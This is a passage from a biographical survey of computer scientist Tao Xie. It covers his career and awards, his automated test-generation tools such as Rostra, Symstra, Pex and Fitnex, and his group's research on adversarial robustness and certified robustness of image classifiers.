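# Tao Xie: career in software testing and trustworthy machine learning

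## Career, posts and honours

Tao Xie is a computer scientist from China who works on software engineering. He specialises in software testing, especially tools that write tests automatically. He has held a chair at Peking University in Beijing since 2019, and previously taught at two American universities. He also works on the reliability of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, and on software for open processor designs.

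### From programs to neural networks

Testing means running a program and examining its output. A test input is the data or sequence of calls that the tester gives the program. To tell a right result from a wrong one, the tester also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, but many programs have none beyond what their programmers had in mind. In static analysis, a tool works out properties of the program from its code, without running it. No tool can follow every possible run one by one, so it uses an abstraction, a simplified description that covers every behaviour but is less precise. For example, it might keep only the range of a variable, say 0 to 10, instead of each value. If the program divides by that variable, the tool warns of a division by zero, but the warning may be false because the variable may never be zero.

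A neural network classifier is also a program, though nobody writes its rules. It takes an input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic and picks the label with the highest score. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in that arithmetic. Missing specifications, a long-standing problem in software testing, are a worse problem for classifiers because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Classifiers are also known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. This weakness suggests a partial specification, that a change too small for a person to notice should not alter the label. A tool can check for that without knowing the correct label.

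Xie's biographies do not explain why he took up neural networks, though the subject plainly overlaps with software testing. His lists of interests show roughly when he began this work. His University of Illinois biography from around 2020 includes "intelligent software engineering", the area where software engineering and AI meet. His Peking University homepage, *Tao Xie*, adds trustworthy AI.

### Degrees and university posts

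Xie earned a bachelor's degree at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1997 and a master's at Peking University in 2000, with Hong Mei as his adviser. At the University of Washington in Seattle, he earned a second master's in 2002 and a doctorate under David Notkin in August 2005. His dissertation was on testing programs that have no specification. The curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Tao Xie* lists all four degrees. Peking University's *Xie, Tao* leaves out the Washington master's but otherwise agrees.

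North Carolina State University hired him as an assistant professor in August 2005, and he founded his research group, the Automated Software Engineering Laboratory, the same year. In 2009 the US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER Award, its grant for promising junior faculty. The award was worth $425,000, according to NC State University's *Xie Honored*. He received tenure in August 2010, a year early according to Peking University. NC State University's *Xie Named Sigma Xi Outstanding Young Researcher* (2010) lists him as an assistant professor in April 2010, and NC State University's *NCSU CSC Dept News* (2011) lists him as an associate professor, which is consistent with that date.

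The CAREER Award can cause confusion because another Tao Xie won one in 2009. San Diego State University's *dr tao xie receives tenure* is about that researcher, who studies storage systems and high-performance computing. To check who wrote a paper, readers can use the software engineer's unique identifier in the ORCID registry of researchers, 0000-0002-6731-216X.

Xie joined Illinois as a tenured associate professor in July 2013, as Illinois CS announced in *Kloeckner and Xie join CS*, and became a full professor in August 2017. His research on certifying neural networks began at Illinois, in joint work with Bo Li and Linyi Li. During his years in the United States, he was also a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research, where he worked on the test generator Pex. By 2016, his collaboration with Microsoft Research had produced more than 60 joint publications, according to the Coordinated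 Science Laboratory's *Xie recognized as Microsoft Research Outstanding Collaborator*.

Peking University made Xie a chair professor in August 2019, but Academia Europaea's *Tao Xie* lists his Illinois professorship as lasting until May 2022. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) announced its new Fellows in late 2019, Illinois CS's *Jacobson, Nahrstedt, and Xie Among Eight 2019 AAAS Fellows From Illinois* (2019) included him among the department's professors. Three days later, Fan's *Peking University Professor Xie Tao elected 2019 Fellow of AAAS* (2019) reported the same election and identified him as a Peking University professor. The honour society Sigma Xi also placed him at Peking University in *Members Elected as 2019 AAAS Fellows* (2019). In April 2021, Seidlitz's *Three 2021 ACM SIGSOFT Award Winners with Ties to Illinois CS* (2021) described his connection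 to Illinois more loosely, calling the winners "either currently or recently associated" with the department. A long leave of absence from Illinois would be consistent with all of this, but neither university mentions one in these notices.

### Fellowships

Xie became a Fellow of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, in 2018, of AAAS in 2019, and of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2021, each time "for contributions to software testing and analytics". The source for this wording is the awards booklet for IEEE (IEEE, 2018) and Peking University's faculty page for AAAS and ACM. Software analytics means mining the data that software projects and running services produce, such as logs and usage records, to help developers make decisions. Two typical examples, both listed in Xie's *Publications by Types*, are a 2018 paper on usage patterns in a large app store and a 2017 report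 on handling incidents in an online service. The three fellowships therefore honour his older work and are not evidence about the quality of his research on neural networks.

The societies choose their Fellows differently. IEEE's board of directors confers the grade on at most 0.1 percent of the voting members in a year. According to the IEEE Education Society's *IEEE Fellow*, a candidate must already be a senior member and have belonged to IEEE for at least five full years. AAAS has broader criteria and accepts teaching, administration and public communication of science as grounds for election. Under AAAS's rules for 2025, a candidate needs four years of unbroken membership. Three existing Fellows can nominate the candidate, at most one of them from the candidate's own institution, and the AAAS Council votes on the names that its section committees have approved. It elected 443 Fellows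 in 2019, 24 of them in Xie's section, by Fan's count. ACM reserves the title for the top 1 percent of its members and considers service as well as technical achievement. ACM (2022) announced 71 Fellows for the 2021 class.

The China Computer Federation elected Xie as one of nine Fellows in December 2021, again for his work on testing and software analysis, and also for his work on the federation's academic exchanges, according to Peking University's *Congratulations to Professor Xie Tao...* (2022). The Chinese Institute of Electronics made him a Fellow in 2024.

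Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected Xie a foreign member in 2022. Its *Nomination Process* sets stricter requirements for candidates outside Europe than for residents. Two ordinary members who live and work in Europe must nominate the candidate and show both sustained academic excellence and a strong, continuing collaboration with European institutions. Short visits and conferences do not count as collaboration. The academy has revised the document three times since Xie's election, so the requirements in 2022 may have been somewhat different.

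### Awards for research, service and teaching

A 2007 paper by Xie and Suresh Thummalapenta, then his doctoral student at North Carolina State, won the Most Influential Paper Award at the 2021 Automated Software Engineering conference, according to Peking University's *Professor Tao Xie from the Department of Computer Science and Technology...* (2021). Their tool, PARSEWeb, helps programmers reuse open-source code that they find on the web. Xie also received Microsoft Research's Outstanding Collaborator Award in 2016, China's Xplorer Prize in 2020, and the Foundational Contribution Award of the Mining Software Repositories conference in 2022.

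Xie has won service awards from the two bodies that organise much of the field's activity. The software engineering council of the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2020. The citation in the IEEE Computer Society's *2020 IEEE CS TCSE Distinguished Service Award* covers conferences, journals, research seminars and his work for the research community in China. SIGSOFT, ACM's special interest group on software engineering, gave him its service award in 2021. Seidlitz describes some of the work behind it, including nine years on ACM's history committee, two years helping to run the SIGSOFT prize for doctoral dissertations, and an award Xie started for early-career researchers. Xie told Seidlitz that he owed this commitment to Notkin, his late adviser, who had also won the SIGSOFT service award and had worked to bring a wider range of people into computing.

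Xie won SIGSOFT's Influential Educator Award in 2023, the year after he sat on its selection committee. Notkin had received it in 2012. The award recognises influence on the field through teaching, mentoring, writing or policy. ACM SIGSOFT's *Influential Educator Award* cites Xie's mentoring of graduate students and junior researchers, his efforts for underrepresented groups, and "innovation in educational tooling". One such tool is Code Hunt, a programming game based on Pex. Mercer (2017) describes it as widely used in programming contests, and the Coordinated Science Laboratory reported that more than 100,000 students had practised with it.

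### Journals and conferences

For much of his career, Xie has helped decide what the field publishes. The dates below come from Academia Europaea, except for the end date of his term at *Software Testing, Verification and Reliability*, which comes from Peking University.

| Journal or conference | Xie's role | Years |
|---|---|---|
| *Software Testing, Verification and Reliability* (STVR) | Co-editor-in-chief | 2019–2024 |
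| *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* (TSE) | Associate editor | 2016–2020 |
| *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM) | Associate editor | From 2020 |
| *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* (TOIT) | Associate editor | 2015–2021 |
| *Communications of the ACM* (CACM) | Editorial board, special sections | From 2018 |
| *Journal of Computer Science and Technology* | Leading editor, software systems | From 2014 |
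| International Conference on Software Maintenance | Program co-chair | 2009 |
| Mining Software Repositories | Program co-chair | 2011, 2012 |
| International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) | Program chair | 2015 |
| Richard Tapia Celebration of Diversity in Computing | Program chair, then general chair | 2017, 2018 |
| China National Computer Congress | Program chair | 2020 |
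| International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) | Program co-chair | 2021 |

At a journal, an associate editor usually picks a paper's reviewers and recommends a decision, and the editor-in-chief makes the final decision. A conference's program chair recruits the committee that reviews the submissions, assigns the papers, settles disagreements and approves the final list. Software engineering researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and ICSE is the field's main one, so its program chairs have considerable influence for the one year they serve.

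### Posts in 2025 and 2026

Xie's recent posts extend well beyond testing. At Peking University he chairs the Department of Software Science and Engineering and is a deputy director of a Ministry of Education laboratory for high-confidence software. He has also returned to Fudan as an adjunct professor and as dean of its Institute of Systems for Advanced Computing. In Shanghai he is dean of the Institute of Systems for Open Computing and secretary general of the Open Processor Innovation Center. In Beijing he is chairman and director of the Tongming Lake Information Technology Application Innovation Center and chief scientist of the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip. Peking University lists all these posts without starting dates, and its list is the only source here for the Fudan, Shanghai and Tongming Lake posts.

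Much of this work concerns RISC-V, an open standard that defines the basic instructions a processor understands. Any company may build chips to the standard without paying for a licence. A processor needs compilers, operating systems and libraries to be useful, and this software is the part of the work closest to Xie's own training. He chairs the RISC-V+AI Computility Ecosystem, a committee on RISC-V and AI computing, and was conference co-chair of the 2024 RISC-V Summit China.

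Peking University also lists him as chair of the special interest group on AI and machine learning at RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard. The group's own record, RISC-V International's *RVG 5*, lists Xie first, ahead of David Chen of Alibaba, but without a title. It names Xichuan Zhou as chair for 2023–2024, so Xie probably took over after that. The group studies new instructions that would speed up AI programs, including instructions for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. It also studies the compact number formats that these programs use to save memory. It aims to improve the software that translates trained networks into RISC-V code and to settle how to measure the results.

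In 2026 Xie turned his old laboratory into the Advanced System Engineering Joint Lab, according to Peking University. The new name keeps the initials ASE but drops the words "automated" and "software".

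## Generating tests for programs that have no specification

In his 2005 dissertation, *Improving Effectiveness of Automated Software Testing in the Absence of Specifications*, Xie named two difficulties in testing a program automatically. The tool needs inputs that exercise the program thoroughly, and someone has to decide whether each result is right. A specification helps with both because it defines which inputs are legal and what results are correct.

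Without a specification, a tool can still detect a crash, but a developer has to judge everything else by reading the outputs. Nobody will do that for thousands of tests, so the dissertation offers several ways to reduce the reading. One method starts from the developer's existing tests and infers properties that held in all of them, for example that a method never returned a negative number. If a generated test breaks one of these properties, the tool shows it to the developer, who decides whether it has exposed a bug or a legitimate case that the existing tests missed. In *Research*, Xie describes building this from existing tools such as Daikon, which inferred the properties, and Jtest, Parasoft's commercial test generator for Java. Another method runs the same tests on two versions of a program and compares their internal behaviour as well as their outputs, so the old version serves as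 a rough specification for the new one.

### Rostra and redundant tests

Many generated tests are not worth running. In an object-oriented language such as Java, a program keeps its data in objects and works on them through methods, so a test is a sequence of method calls on an object. An object's state is the data it holds at a given moment. *Rostra* (Xie, Marinov and Notkin, 2004) relies on the fact that a method with no randomness does the same thing each time it is called with the same arguments on an object in the same state. It therefore defines a test as redundant if the other tests have already made all of its calls from equivalent states.

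Their example is a stack of integers, where "push" adds a number on top and "pop" removes the top one. Test 1 checks whether the stack is empty, pushes 3 and 2, pops the 2 and pushes 5. Test 2 pushes 3 and then 5. Test 2 is redundant once Test 1 has run, because both tests push 3 onto an empty stack and 5 onto a stack that holds only 3.

A tool can easily miss this because the stack keeps its numbers in an array, and popping lowers the count without erasing anything. In Test 1, the old 2 is still in memory when the 5 is pushed. Xie and his co-authors tried five ways of deciding whether two states are equivalent. Comparing the calls that produced each state does not catch Test 2, and neither does comparing everything in memory. The two techniques that catch it use the class's "equals" method, in which the programmer has defined when two stacks count as the same.

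They applied Rostra to tests that two tools had generated for 11 Java classes. Jtest 4.5 made sequences of up to three calls, including 6,205 tests for one 535-line class. About 90 percent of the Jtest tests were redundant, whether Rostra compared everything in memory or used "equals". JCrasher, an academic tool, made only single calls, and more than 50 percent of its tests were redundant for half of the classes.

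Removing tests is safe only if the remaining ones find as many faults. Xie and colleagues checked this by measuring branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that the tests run, and by planting small faults to see how many the tests caught. Comparing everything in memory removed about 90 percent of the Jtest tests with no loss on either measure. The methods that used "equals" lost a little on two programs. The classes were small and most were data structures, so the 90 percent figure can't be generalized to all generated tests.

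Parasoft changed Jtest twice in 2004, according to Xie. He and his co-authors released their first results in a technical report that January. On 3 February Parasoft announced Jtest 5.0, which no longer let users ask for longer call sequences. The report probably did not cause that change, because a few weeks is very little time to redesign a product. The second change is more clearly linked to their work. In September Parasoft told them that the unreleased Jtest 6.0 had fixed the redundancy they had identified and brought back the longer sequences. Parasoft also invited Xie to give a talk that November. He does not say whether the company used Rostra's method or one of its own.

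### Symstra

Rostra could also generate tests by trying every sequence of calls up to a given length and skipping states it had already seen. But somebody had to choose the numbers to pass to each method, and if they chose poorly, the tests could miss important behaviour. In *Symstra*, Xie, Marinov and colleagues avoided this choice by passing symbols instead of numbers, a technique from the 1970s called symbolic execution.

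They illustrated it with a binary search tree, a data structure that puts smaller numbers to the left of a node and larger ones to the right. Inserting an unknown number x1 into an empty tree gives a tree with one node. Inserting a second unknown, x2, has three possible outcomes:

- If x2 is greater than x1, it goes to the right.
- If x2 is less than x1, it goes to the left.
- If the two are equal, the tree does not change.

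These three cases cover every possible pair of integers. The third leaves a one-node tree, which Symstra has already explored, so it drops that case and everything that follows from it. For each remaining case, a constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) supplies actual numbers. To make x2 less than x1, for instance, the solver chose −999,999 for x1 and −1,000,000 for x2.

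Xie and his co-authors compared the two tools on seven Java classes, with 512 MB of memory. They gave Rostra as many different integers as there were calls in the sequence. The table gives some of the results.

| Class | Maximum calls | Symstra: time, tests, branch coverage | Rostra: time, tests, branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 5 | 0.6 s, 25, 100% | 32.6 s, 8,591, 100% |
| Binary search tree | 6 | 28.5 s, 1,274, 100% | 23.1 s, 7,188, 100% |
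| Binomial heap | 6 | 2.6 s, 66, 84.3% | 50.9 s, 12,168, 84.3% |
| Tree map | 7 | 19.5 s, 572, 84.1% | 41.9 s, 6,580, 84.1% |
| Heap array | 7 | 4.8 s, 109, 100% | Out of memory |

Symstra could go on to longer sequences after Rostra had run out of memory, because one symbolic state stands for many concrete ones. Where both tools finished, they reached the same coverage, and the search tree results show that Symstra was not always faster. Longer sequences did not always raise coverage, and on the tree map Symstra's was still 84.1 percent at eight calls.

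Xie and colleagues also noted that Symstra cannot deal precisely with an array when the position to look up is an unknown, which happens in hash maps, a very common data structure. Xie reports that researchers at NASA Ames added a modified version of the method to Java PathFinder, their program checker, and that a Microsoft Research group built the techniques into its test generators for C#.

### Dynamic symbolic execution

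Pex, Microsoft Research's test generator for C# and other .NET languages, uses dynamic symbolic execution. It runs a program, records the branch conditions met along the way, then changes those conditions and solves them to find inputs that take new paths. Tillmann, in *Deep Dive into Pex*, credits the method to earlier papers, including two from 2005 by other groups, so it did not originate with Xie or the Pex team.

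Tillmann, who worked on Pex at Microsoft, explained it with a small method called CoverMe, which takes an array of integers. The method returns at once if the array is null, meaning there is no array. If the array has at least one element and the first is 1234567890, the method throws an exception marked "bug". Pex finds the bug in four runs, while a tool that picked the first element at random would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding it.

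| Run | Input | Conditions the run met | Condition solved for the next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | null | a is null | a is not null |
| 2 | Empty array | a is not null; its length is not above 0 | a is not null and its length is above 0 |
| 3 | {0} | a is not null; its length is above 0; a[0] is not 1234567890 | a is not null, its length is above 0 and a[0] is 1234567890 |
| 4 | {1234567890} | a is not null; its length is above 0; a[0] is 1234567890 | None, as no path is left |

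In each row, Pex keeps the conditions that led to a branch, negates the condition at that branch, and passes the result to Z3, Microsoft's constraint solver.

Exceptions are easy to recognise as failures, but the same search can also check correctness if a programmer has added assertions, which are lines stating that a condition must hold at that point in the program. Pex treats each assertion as another branch, and an input that makes the condition false exposes a bug. Writing a few assertions is much less work than writing a full specification.

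The method depends on the solver and on control over the program's inputs. Pex had no exact procedure for text or fractional numbers, so it searched by trial and error and could miss paths. It also ran the code it was testing, which could do harm. Tillmann gives the example of a program that formats the hard disk if a certain file contains a certain line. Pex could not control the file's contents, and reaching that branch would erase the disk. The team therefore supplied Moles, a companion tool that replaces such outside calls with harmless substitutes.

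### Fitnex and the number of paths

CoverMe has only four paths. Each further branch can double the number, and a loop can repeat its branches on every pass, so most real programs have far too many paths to try them all. How much of the program a tool reaches therefore depends on the order in which it tries them. Xie, Tillmann and colleagues proposed a way to choose this order, called Fitnex, in *Fitness-Guided Path Exploration in Dynamic Symbolic Execution*.

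The method in their example takes a number x and an array y. If x is 90, the method adds 1 to x for every element of the array equal to 15, then tests whether x is 110, which is true only if the array holds exactly 20 fifteens. Even if the tool limits the loop to 20 passes, there are 2^20 paths through it, about a million, and only one of them brings x to 110.

Fitnex gives each completed run a fitness value, the distance between the two sides of the comparison it is trying to satisfy. Here that is |110 − x|, and lower is better. Suppose that Pex has already made five runs:

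| x at the start | Array y | x at the end | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 0 | Worst possible, as the run never reached the comparison |
| 90 | {0} | 90 | 20 |
| 90 | {15} | 91 | 19 |
| 90 | {15, 0} | 91 | 19 |
| 90 | {15, 15} | 92 | 18 |

The last run is the closest, but Pex still has to choose which of its branches to reverse. Fitnex therefore also scores each branch in the program by how much reversing it has improved fitness on average. Changing an element from "not 15" to "15" improved the fitness by 1. So did going round the loop once more, when the solver put a 15 in the new position. Fitnex subtracts the branch's average gain from the run's fitness and picks the lowest result. The lowest here is 18 − 1 = 17, for going round the loop again in the last run, so the array grows by one element. Pex reaches the target after another 18 to 36 runs, depending on how often the solver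 fills the new position with a 15.

The evaluation used 30 small test programs that the Pex developers had drawn from real C# code before Fitnex existed. Each contained statements that were hard to reach, and the evaluation measured how many runs each strategy needed to reach them, up to a limit of 1,000. On average, Pex with Fitnex was 5.2 times as fast as choosing branches at random. Pex without Fitnex was 1.9 times as fast, and a breadth-first search, which tries the shortest paths first, was slightly slower than random choice. Pex reached every target with or without Fitnex, while random choice failed on two programs and breadth-first search on five.

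A few programs account for much of the average speed-up of 5.2. In the run counts that Xie and colleagues published, five of the 30 programs had speed-ups of between 10 and 42 times, and the other 25 averaged only about 1.7. Pex with Fitnex was slower than random choice on eight programs. Xie and colleagues call these losses marginal, but on one program Fitnex took 91 runs and random choice took 24, and on another the counts were 122 and 43. The evidence for Fitnex therefore comes mainly from the hardest programs, where the other strategies took hundreds of runs or failed.

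The paper explains the slow cases with an example in which no input can reach the target. A loop runs 100 times and counts the positive numbers in an array, and a later line checks whether the count is above 100. Each extra positive number improves the fitness, so Fitnex keeps searching, although a person can see that the count can't exceed 100.

In other cases the fitness value gives no guidance. If no run has reached the comparison, every run gets the same worst score. A true-or-false condition also gives no measure of how close a run came to satisfying it, although Fitnex can sometimes measure the earlier comparison that set the condition's value. Pex therefore alternates between Fitnex and several other strategies. This combination became the default in public releases of Pex starting in September 2008.

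### From Pex to Code Hunt and IntelliTest

Before Xie joined the Pex project, Wolfram Schulte of Microsoft Research had sat on his dissertation committee and worked with him on Symstra. Moone, in *Xie’s Collaboration on Pex Benefits Microsoft and CS Education*, reports that Xie began consulting on Pex in 2007 and spent several summers there. His main technical contribution was Fitnex, an algorithm he told Moone he "helped design and implement". He is first author of the Fitnex paper, with Nikolai Tillmann, Peli de Halleux and Schulte.

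Tillmann and de Halleux started the website Pex for Fun in 2010 so that people in their training workshops could try Pex without installing it. Xie found that it "was not a whole lot of fun" and suggested Coding Duels, in which a player tries to write a program that behaves like a hidden one. Judith Bishop of Microsoft Research then joined the team to design Code Hunt, a version for students and teachers that opened in 2014.

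In a duel, the hidden program serves as the specification. Pex runs both programs on the same inputs, looking for one where the results differ. In an example from Tillmann, the hidden program computes factorials and the player's program returns its input. The two agree on 1 and 2 but not on 3, where the hidden program gives 6. If Pex finds no difference within 30 seconds, the player wins, so a win does not prove that the programs behave the same. Tillmann advised people who write puzzles to use few branches, limit the size of arrays and avoid fractional numbers, so that Pex can handle the search.

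Microsoft also added both tools to Visual Studio, its programming environment. Moles was included in 2012 under the name Fakes, and Pex followed in Visual Studio 2015 as IntelliTest, which Moone describes as "essentially, Pex". Xie told Moone that Microsoft's infrastructure let his students work on the complications of real programs, and that he learned from close contact with the company which problems mattered in practice.

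Microsoft is phasing out IntelliTest. The project's web page, Microsoft Research's *Pex and Moles* (2007), has a notice that the project "has reached its conclusion", and Microsoft lists IntelliTest as deprecated in Visual Studio 2026, meaning that it advises against using it. Visual Studio 2022 still supports the tool, but only in the Enterprise edition and only for .NET Framework, the older, Windows-only form of .NET. Visual Studio Magazine (2023) reported on a preview version that extended it to newer code, but support for .NET 6 never got beyond the preview.

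Microsoft now recommends a tool that uses a language model instead. *GitHub Copilot Testing for .NET Brings AI-powered Unit Tests to Visual Studio* (2026) announced its general release in February. The tool writes tests for C# code, builds and runs them, tries to fix any that fail and reports the change in coverage. A developer can ask for tests in ordinary language and so supply part of the missing specification. Otherwise the difficulty from Xie's dissertation remains, because when a generated test fails, either the test or the program may be wrong.

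### Software analytics

Software analytics, the other subject of Xie's fellowship citations, can use stack traces, which list the function calls in progress at a given moment. A developer can learn little from a single trace of a slow program, but a pattern of calls that recurs in slow runs points to a likely cause. This approach also suits performance problems because users can often tell that a program is too slow even when nobody has specified how fast it should be. In 2012 Xie published a paper with Shi Han, Yingnong Dang, Song Ge and Dongmei Zhang on mining millions of stack traces for performance problems. Academia Europaea includes it among his selected publications, along with a 2008 paper on detecting duplicate bug reports from their wording and from records of the program's execution.

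## Certifying that small input changes cannot alter a neural network's answer

Xie's work on adversarial examples with Bo Li, a machine learning security researcher, started with an empirical defence, which is tested against known attacks but not guaranteed to stop new ones. Xie, Bo Li and Linyi Li then turned to certified robustness, a guarantee that no input change within a stated size alters the model's answer. Xie co-authored all the group's papers described below but was first author of none.

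### MulDef and random choice

Attackers who have full access to a model usually use its gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to increase the model's error. A defender can add the resulting adversarial examples to the training data, but the attacker can then compute the new model's gradient and use it to create new examples. In *MULDEF*, Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed training several models and picking one at random for each input, so that the attacker doesn't know which gradient to use.

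They trained the second model on the original data plus adversarial examples made against the first, the third on examples made against the first two, and so on. If an adversarial example fools only the model it was made for, a random choice among N models avoids that model with probability (N−1)/N, or 80 percent with five models.

In practice, one example often fools several models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, examples from a basic gradient attack fooled an average of 2.47 out of five models. Choosing a model at random therefore avoids the fooled ones only 51 percent of the time, which is close to the 50 percent accuracy that Srisakaokul and colleagues measured under this attack.

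They reported that up to five models raised accuracy under attack by 22 to 74 percentage points. In a harder test, the attacker knew all five models and increased the sum of their errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, MulDef kept 22.4 percent accuracy under the stronger version of this attack, while a single undefended model had almost none under the ordinary version. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 22.7 and 15.2 percent, a gain of less than 8 points, which is well below the reported range. In a master's thesis supervised by Xie and Bo Li, *Multi-model-based defense against adversarial examples for neural networks*, Srisakaokul (2020) added tests on a third image set, Tiny ImageNet, and gave the range as 19 to 78 points.

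Later work suggests that even 22 percent was too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that an attack on the models' combined error can end up targeting an average of the models and fool none of them. Their own attack takes the models one at a time and keeps a change only if the family's average accuracy does not rise. They tested it on a pair of CIFAR-10 models, the second trained on adversarial examples for the first, much as in MulDef. Measured accuracy fell from 61.1 percent under the older attack to 40.7 percent under the new one. A single model that had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training process, scored 45.7 percent. For a family of three deliberately varied models, accuracy fell from 43.4 to 14.9 percent. These were not MulDef's models, but MulDef's hardest test used the same kind of combined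 error.

Choosing between models at random can still help. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it does for two models. On some inputs, the attacker can fool each model separately but cannot fool both with the same change. Random choice helps if the share of such inputs exceeds the difference between the two models' error rates under attack. If the error rates are 50 and 55 percent, more than 5 percent of inputs must be of this kind. If 20 percent are, choosing each model half the time lowers the error rate to 42.5 percent. Such inputs are rare because a change that fools one model often fools the other. Dbouk and Shanbhag nevertheless used the theory to train families of models that were about as robust as the best alternatives and needed much less computing.

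*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey led by Linyi Li, gave this cycle of defence and attack as the reason to study certification. A defence that withstands existing attacks may still fail against one designed later to target it. The cycle has continued since the survey. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used a stronger, tailored attack to show that a defence with a claimed 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 was not highly robust. Adversarial training is the main exception, and Dbouk and Shanbhag noted in 2023 that it remained unbroken.

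### What a certificate proves

If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", the margin of the true class over "dog" is 2. To certify the answer, a tool has to show that this margin stays above zero for every permitted change to the photograph, and likewise for every other class. In symbols, for an input x with true class y and a permitted change of size ε, the condition for each other class j is:

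minimum of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ within ε of x > 0

The limit on the input change can apply to each colour value, such as 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. It can also apply to the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Finding the exact minimum is hard. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once a tool has fixed which units are positive, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to compute. The tool can therefore split the problem into two cases at each unit, but each split may double the number of cases. This method is called complete verification because an adversarial example exists whenever the tool cannot certify an input. Incomplete verification replaces each unit with simpler bounds and computes a value that the true margin cannot fall below.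 If that value is positive, the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the network may be vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose.

In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between scale and tightness. Complete methods could handle networks of about 100,000 units within minutes if the networks had been trained to be easy to verify, and about 10,000 units otherwise. Linear bounds work on larger networks, but even the tightest method that bounds each unit separately usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact one.

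They compare this with abstraction in program analysis. A more precise description of the network takes more time and memory, while a looser one fails to certify some safe photographs, much as a static analysis tool gives false warnings. Splitting a unit into two cases makes the description more precise. Training can also help by producing a network that one method describes well, though other methods will often certify it poorly.

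Such a proof can still fail in practice because computers round the results of arithmetic. Li and colleagues cite two groups who found that some complete verifiers ignored rounding errors and that an attacker could exploit this to fool the verifier. A certificate from such a tool may hold under exact arithmetic but not for the network as it runs on a computer. A sound verifier has to include the possible rounding error in its bounds.

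### Randomized smoothing with numbers

In the survey, only methods that used randomized smoothing could certify classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. The classifier labels many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most frequent label. The method works with any architecture because it does not require analysing the network's interior.

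The certificate depends on how often the network gives the true label under noise. If an attacker moves the photograph slightly, the noisy copies of the new version largely overlap with those of the old one, so the vote cannot change much. For Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, the certified radius in Euclidean distance is:

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the true label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and p is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. In the worst case, all the errors lie in the direction the attacker moves, starting 2.33 standard deviations away. Any move shorter than that leaves the true label with more than half the votes.

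A limit on each colour value is much harder to certify. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or d = 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by the same amount produces a Euclidean distance √d times that amount, so converting a Euclidean radius into a limit on each value means dividing it by √d.

| Images | Numbers per image (d) | √d | Euclidean radius | Limit per colour value |
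|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.16 | 5.4/255 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 1.16 | 0.76/255 |

The ImageNet limit is less than one brightness step, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. More noise would give a larger radius for the same p but would also make the photograph harder to recognise.

The tool can only estimate p by sampling, typically with 100,000 noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence, typically 99.9 percent, rather than with certainty. Even if the network labels every copy correctly, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

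### Double sampling and its replication

The formula assumes the worst about where the network's errors lie, because a single probability isn't enough to locate them. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), another paper led by Linyi Li, also measures how often the network is right under a second noise distribution, such as one limited to small changes. If the network is nearly always right there, its errors must lie further out, so the tool can rule out some of the worst cases.

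Their main theorem assumes concentration, meaning that the network makes no errors on some fixed share of the smallest noise samples, such as the smallest half. It also requires generalized Gaussian noise. In a large image, samples of ordinary Gaussian noise all have nearly the same total size, while generalized Gaussian samples vary much more. Under these conditions, the certified radius for large enough images is at least 0.02 × σ × √d. Dividing by √d gives 0.02 × σ per colour value, which no longer shrinks as images grow. When σ is 0.5, this is about 2.6/255.

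No finite number of samples can confirm that a network makes no errors. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sampling error soon limited how far the radius grew. The measured gains were smaller than the theorem might suggest, but they appeared in almost every setting. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified. With the simplest training method and a Euclidean radius of 2.0, it rose from 13.7 to 18.7 percent on ImageNet and from 4.1 to 6.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Both methods used 100,000 samples per image, so the gain did not come from extra sampling.

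Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the experiments at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee. They confirmed the gains for generalized Gaussian noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With standard Gaussian noise, double sampling did as well as the usual certificate or slightly worse. In one CIFAR-10 comparison at radius 1.5, with the same training method and σ at 0.5, double sampling with generalized noise reached 21.1 percent, while the usual certificate with standard noise reached 25.2 percent. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who had conceded that the best existing combination of standard noise and strong training did as well as their method or slightly better.

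The replication team used the original code and got advice from Linyi Li, so they could have missed an error in the code. They also lacked the computing power to test ImageNet, where the images are largest and the theorem matters most.

### Rotation and scaling

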